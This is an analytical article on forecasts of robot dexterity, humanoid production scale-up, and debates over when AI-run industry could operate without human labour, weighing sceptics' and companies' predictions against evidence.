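The model car makes this one of the few general AI questions that require any dexterity. The kit has small screws and fragile parts, and is probably harder to assemble than the furniture that robots still can't put together. But a single success is enough to meet the requirement, and a robot that finished the car in only 5% of its attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. The forecast date is also for the last of the four requirements to be met, so it can't show when forecasters expect a robot to assemble the car. At most, it is a forecast of the first stage on the way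 to automation.

Another Metaculus project collects forecasts of how employment in various occupations will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because of their energy use, speed, cost and "immature perception and dexterity", though he thinks their eventual potential is almost unlimited. Another forecaster expects effects soon because humanoid companies are targeting these jobs. Yann Rivière, who also works on Epoch AI's robot assessments, points to the fifth stage, since replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots.

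### Brooks's predictions and how he scores them

Individual forecasters can be more specific than a survey, and readers can check their predictions against what happened. Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict in mid-2026 |
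|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No laboratory success yet; product dates in danger |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| A robot carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | Correct, scored early |

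These scores are less impressive than they look. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" comes true if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2060 or never, so someone who named late dates for everything would get a perfect score. Brooks partly concedes this, writing that help for the elderly is much further away than 2028 and that Brooks's own expectations of research funding were far too optimistic. The prediction about hands is a better test because it also has a deadline, and it would be wrong if hands were on general sale in 2029 or still missing in 2041.

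In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He attached no measure to this prediction and allows that such dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime, so a robot that did half of what a hotel attendant does could count as evidence for or against it. A fixed set of tasks, such as Holson's second round, with a required success rate and speed, would make it possible to score the prediction.

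In July 2026, Brooks complained that the homes in companies' humanoid videos are really film sets with wide, clear walkways. Two months later, Figure published a test in 30 ordinary homes, which answers part of the complaint. Figure didn't test whether the robot could handle steps and narrow gaps, so the result doesn't fulfil the prediction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic, predicted that in 2026 home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product". With the year almost over, that looks about right. The best evidence on housework in 2026 came from a company's own test. Customers could order 1X's NEO, but no record of its work in their homes has appeared. By his own count, 16 of Marcus's 17 confident forecasts for 2025 were correct.

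Companies promise much faster progress. Brooks reported in September 2025 that many people expected humanoids to take over human jobs within as little as two years, and he called the belief that this would happen even within decades "pure fantasy thinking". The two-year deadline falls in September 2027, and judging by the evidence from workplaces so far, the robots will miss it.

Brooks also quotes Tesla's chief executive as saying that the Optimus humanoid could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. The forecast has no date, so it cannot be proved wrong.

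### How fast factories could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can already do most manual work and ask how quickly factories could then build them.

They estimate that the world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust the trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over six years, production grows about 4,100-fold if it doubles every six months, but only 256-fold if it doubles every nine.

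The forecast uses past surges in demand as a steadier guide. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock to robotics at the end of 2027 would raise production to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

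Limits on parts supply and factory construction lower that range. The scarcest part is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Building ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

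Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands.

The robot in these calculations doesn't have very dexterous hands. Its basic design has about 22 reducers, of which 12 are strain wave gears, the compact kind that fits in wrists and fingers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, a humanoid could need three times as many reducers. If all the additional ones were strain wave gears, today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light factories don't need full dexterity, and that better software has often made up for simple grippers. That is a fair point about the first jobs robots will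 take, but it is hard to reconcile with the starting assumption that robots can do most manual work.

If that assumption is wrong, the surge in demand won't happen. Factories could still build millions of humanoids, but few customers would have a use for them. Denain and Rivière's wartime cases show a similar dependence on demand, since production fell sharply as soon as governments stopped ordering.

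Their figures also help test bolder claims. According to Brooks, the chief executive of one humanoid company expects humanoid robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Suppose production grows at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to ten million a year at the end of 2030, the top of the plausible range. Factories would then build about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years, too few to meet the forecast even if all of them went to US homes.

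Bank of America's forecast of three billion humanoids by 2060 requires much slower growth. If each robot lasted ten years, factories would eventually have to build 300 million a year, which is about 14 doublings from the 2025 level, or one doubling every two and a half years. But growth would have to continue for 35 years, which would happen only if the robots became useful enough for nearly everyone to want one. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank acknowledges technological, regulatory and economic hurdles to getting there from today's $35,000 factory robot.

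### When AI could do without people

The most demanding forecasts concern an economy in which machines do all the work needed to make more machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep running and growing if every human died. The AI systems would have to operate and repair the mines, power plants, chip factories and robot factories. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

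Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains, as it was with self-driving cars, so smarter AI could make good use of bodies much like today's. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. He doubts that current hands can match human touch and precision, and he gives even more weight to energy use and repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and break down within days. After someone builds a robot with all the relevant human abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

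Repairs matter because they could require a lot of human labor. If each robot broke down once a week and took a technician two hours to fix, a million robots would need 50,000 full-time technicians. The robots could do the repairs themselves only if they were dexterous enough to replace a worn motor in another robot's elbow, which is harder than most tasks researchers now test them on.

Lee also expects that for a long time it will be cheapest to have a specialised machine do 95% to 99% of a job and a person do the rest. The remaining work is spread around the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces, so he thinks the AI economy would need far more than a few thousand people. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

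Neither forecast depends entirely on humanlike hands. Cotra's includes the possibility that a superintelligent AI would skip conventional robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines. Lee says cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. He would be persuaded he was wrong if the number of useful humanoids, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, and to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time. Nobody can draw that graph yet because there is no common test for hands.

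Other forecasters describe an "industrial explosion", in which AI-run factories build robots that build more factories. They argue that such an economy could do without waiters, nurses and most other service workers, and would mainly need to automate heavy industry. By their count, only about a third of the work in heavy industry requires moving around and using the hands. Much of the rest is paperwork, monitoring or driving machines. Even the manual third often needs less dexterity than it seems, because a factory can bolt a tool directly to a robot arm instead of using fingers to hold it, and can design new equipment with connectors that are easy for machines to join.

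This is Bicchi's old point about redesigning the surroundings, and Amazon's Vulcan shows that the approach works. The argument is weakest for maintenance and repair, where a fault can occur anywhere, often in a cramped space built for human hands. Supporters accept that routing floppy cables and working by feel behind a panel may take longest to automate. Genesis AI's wire-harnessing video is some evidence that robots can handle cables, but it gives no success rate, so it doesn't show that a factory could rely on the robot.

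The size of the unautomated remainder sets a limit on growth. If people still have to do a share *s* of the work, and the number of workers stays the same, output can grow at most by a factor of

1 / *s*

If people still do 10% of the work, output can grow tenfold before it runs out of workers. At 1% the limit is a hundredfold, and at 0.1% a thousandfold. Output could therefore still grow rapidly at first if robots were less dexterous than forecast, but the difference between 99% and 99.9% automation would later mean a tenfold difference in the limit. Workers who moved in from other jobs would raise the limit somewhat, especially if AI gave them instructions through an earpiece.

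### Would faster AI research solve manipulation?

Forecast timelines for AI itself became much shorter in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

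Neither forecast gives a date for physical automation. AI researchers work at computers, and the project uses "tasks" to mean cognitive tasks, so an AI could reach both milestones even if no robot could hang up a dress shirt. The forecasts matter for robots only if such an AI could also solve manipulation quickly.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that automated researchers would help robotics by designing better learning methods and more realistic simulators, but that physical testing and hardware would still limit progress. Researchers can test a new language model entirely inside a computer, whereas a new way of controlling a robot eventually needs a trial on a real one, which takes longer and breaks things. Even perfect software would be limited by hardware such as weak hands and crude touch sensors.

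Better hardware needs new materials and parts, and the British agency ARIA is funding several attempts to develop them. One group is developing a skin that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, another is working on synthetic muscle fibres, and a third wants to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets. AI could suggest designs for all of these, but Inference Magazine points out that simulation can't fully replace seeing how a material holds up after a month of hard use.

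An invented example shows how much this could slow progress. Suppose a team spends two months designing a hand and four months building it and testing how it wears. If AI made the design work 60 times as fast, it would take a day, but the whole cycle would still take about four months. The team would progress about 1.5 times as fast as before.

More robots can shorten some tests but not others. Wang and colleagues' AI agents needed 45 hours of practice with the T-shaped block, which a hundred pairs of arms could in principle complete in about half an hour. But more robots can't replace a long wear test on a single hand. If 1,000 hands make 5,000 picks each, they make five million picks in total, but the results don't show how one hand holds up after five million.

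A reader replied that the article was wrong to look for the solution in a long research programme on robot learning. People learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, the reader argued, so an AI that was better than people at everything could do the same with the robots that already exist.

RoboDojo supports this reply for work with grippers. Its operators could do every real-world task, so the limit there is control, which smarter AI should improve.

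The reply is weaker for fingered hands. Better control can achieve more with them than a teleoperator can, as Yin and colleagues' policy showed, but it can't make up for motors that are too weak. Speed is another obstacle, because an AI model that reasons between movements is still slow.

The two sides therefore make different predictions about existing robots. If control is the main limit, success rates on the same arms should keep rising with each new AI model, even on difficult contact tasks such as inserting an Ethernet plug. If hardware is the main limit, success rates on those tasks should level off until the robots get better fingers or sensors. RoboDojo's simulated scores are consistent with control being the main limit. Robots' continuing difficulty with the Ethernet plug is so far consistent with a hardware limit, though a later AI model might insert it with the same gripper.
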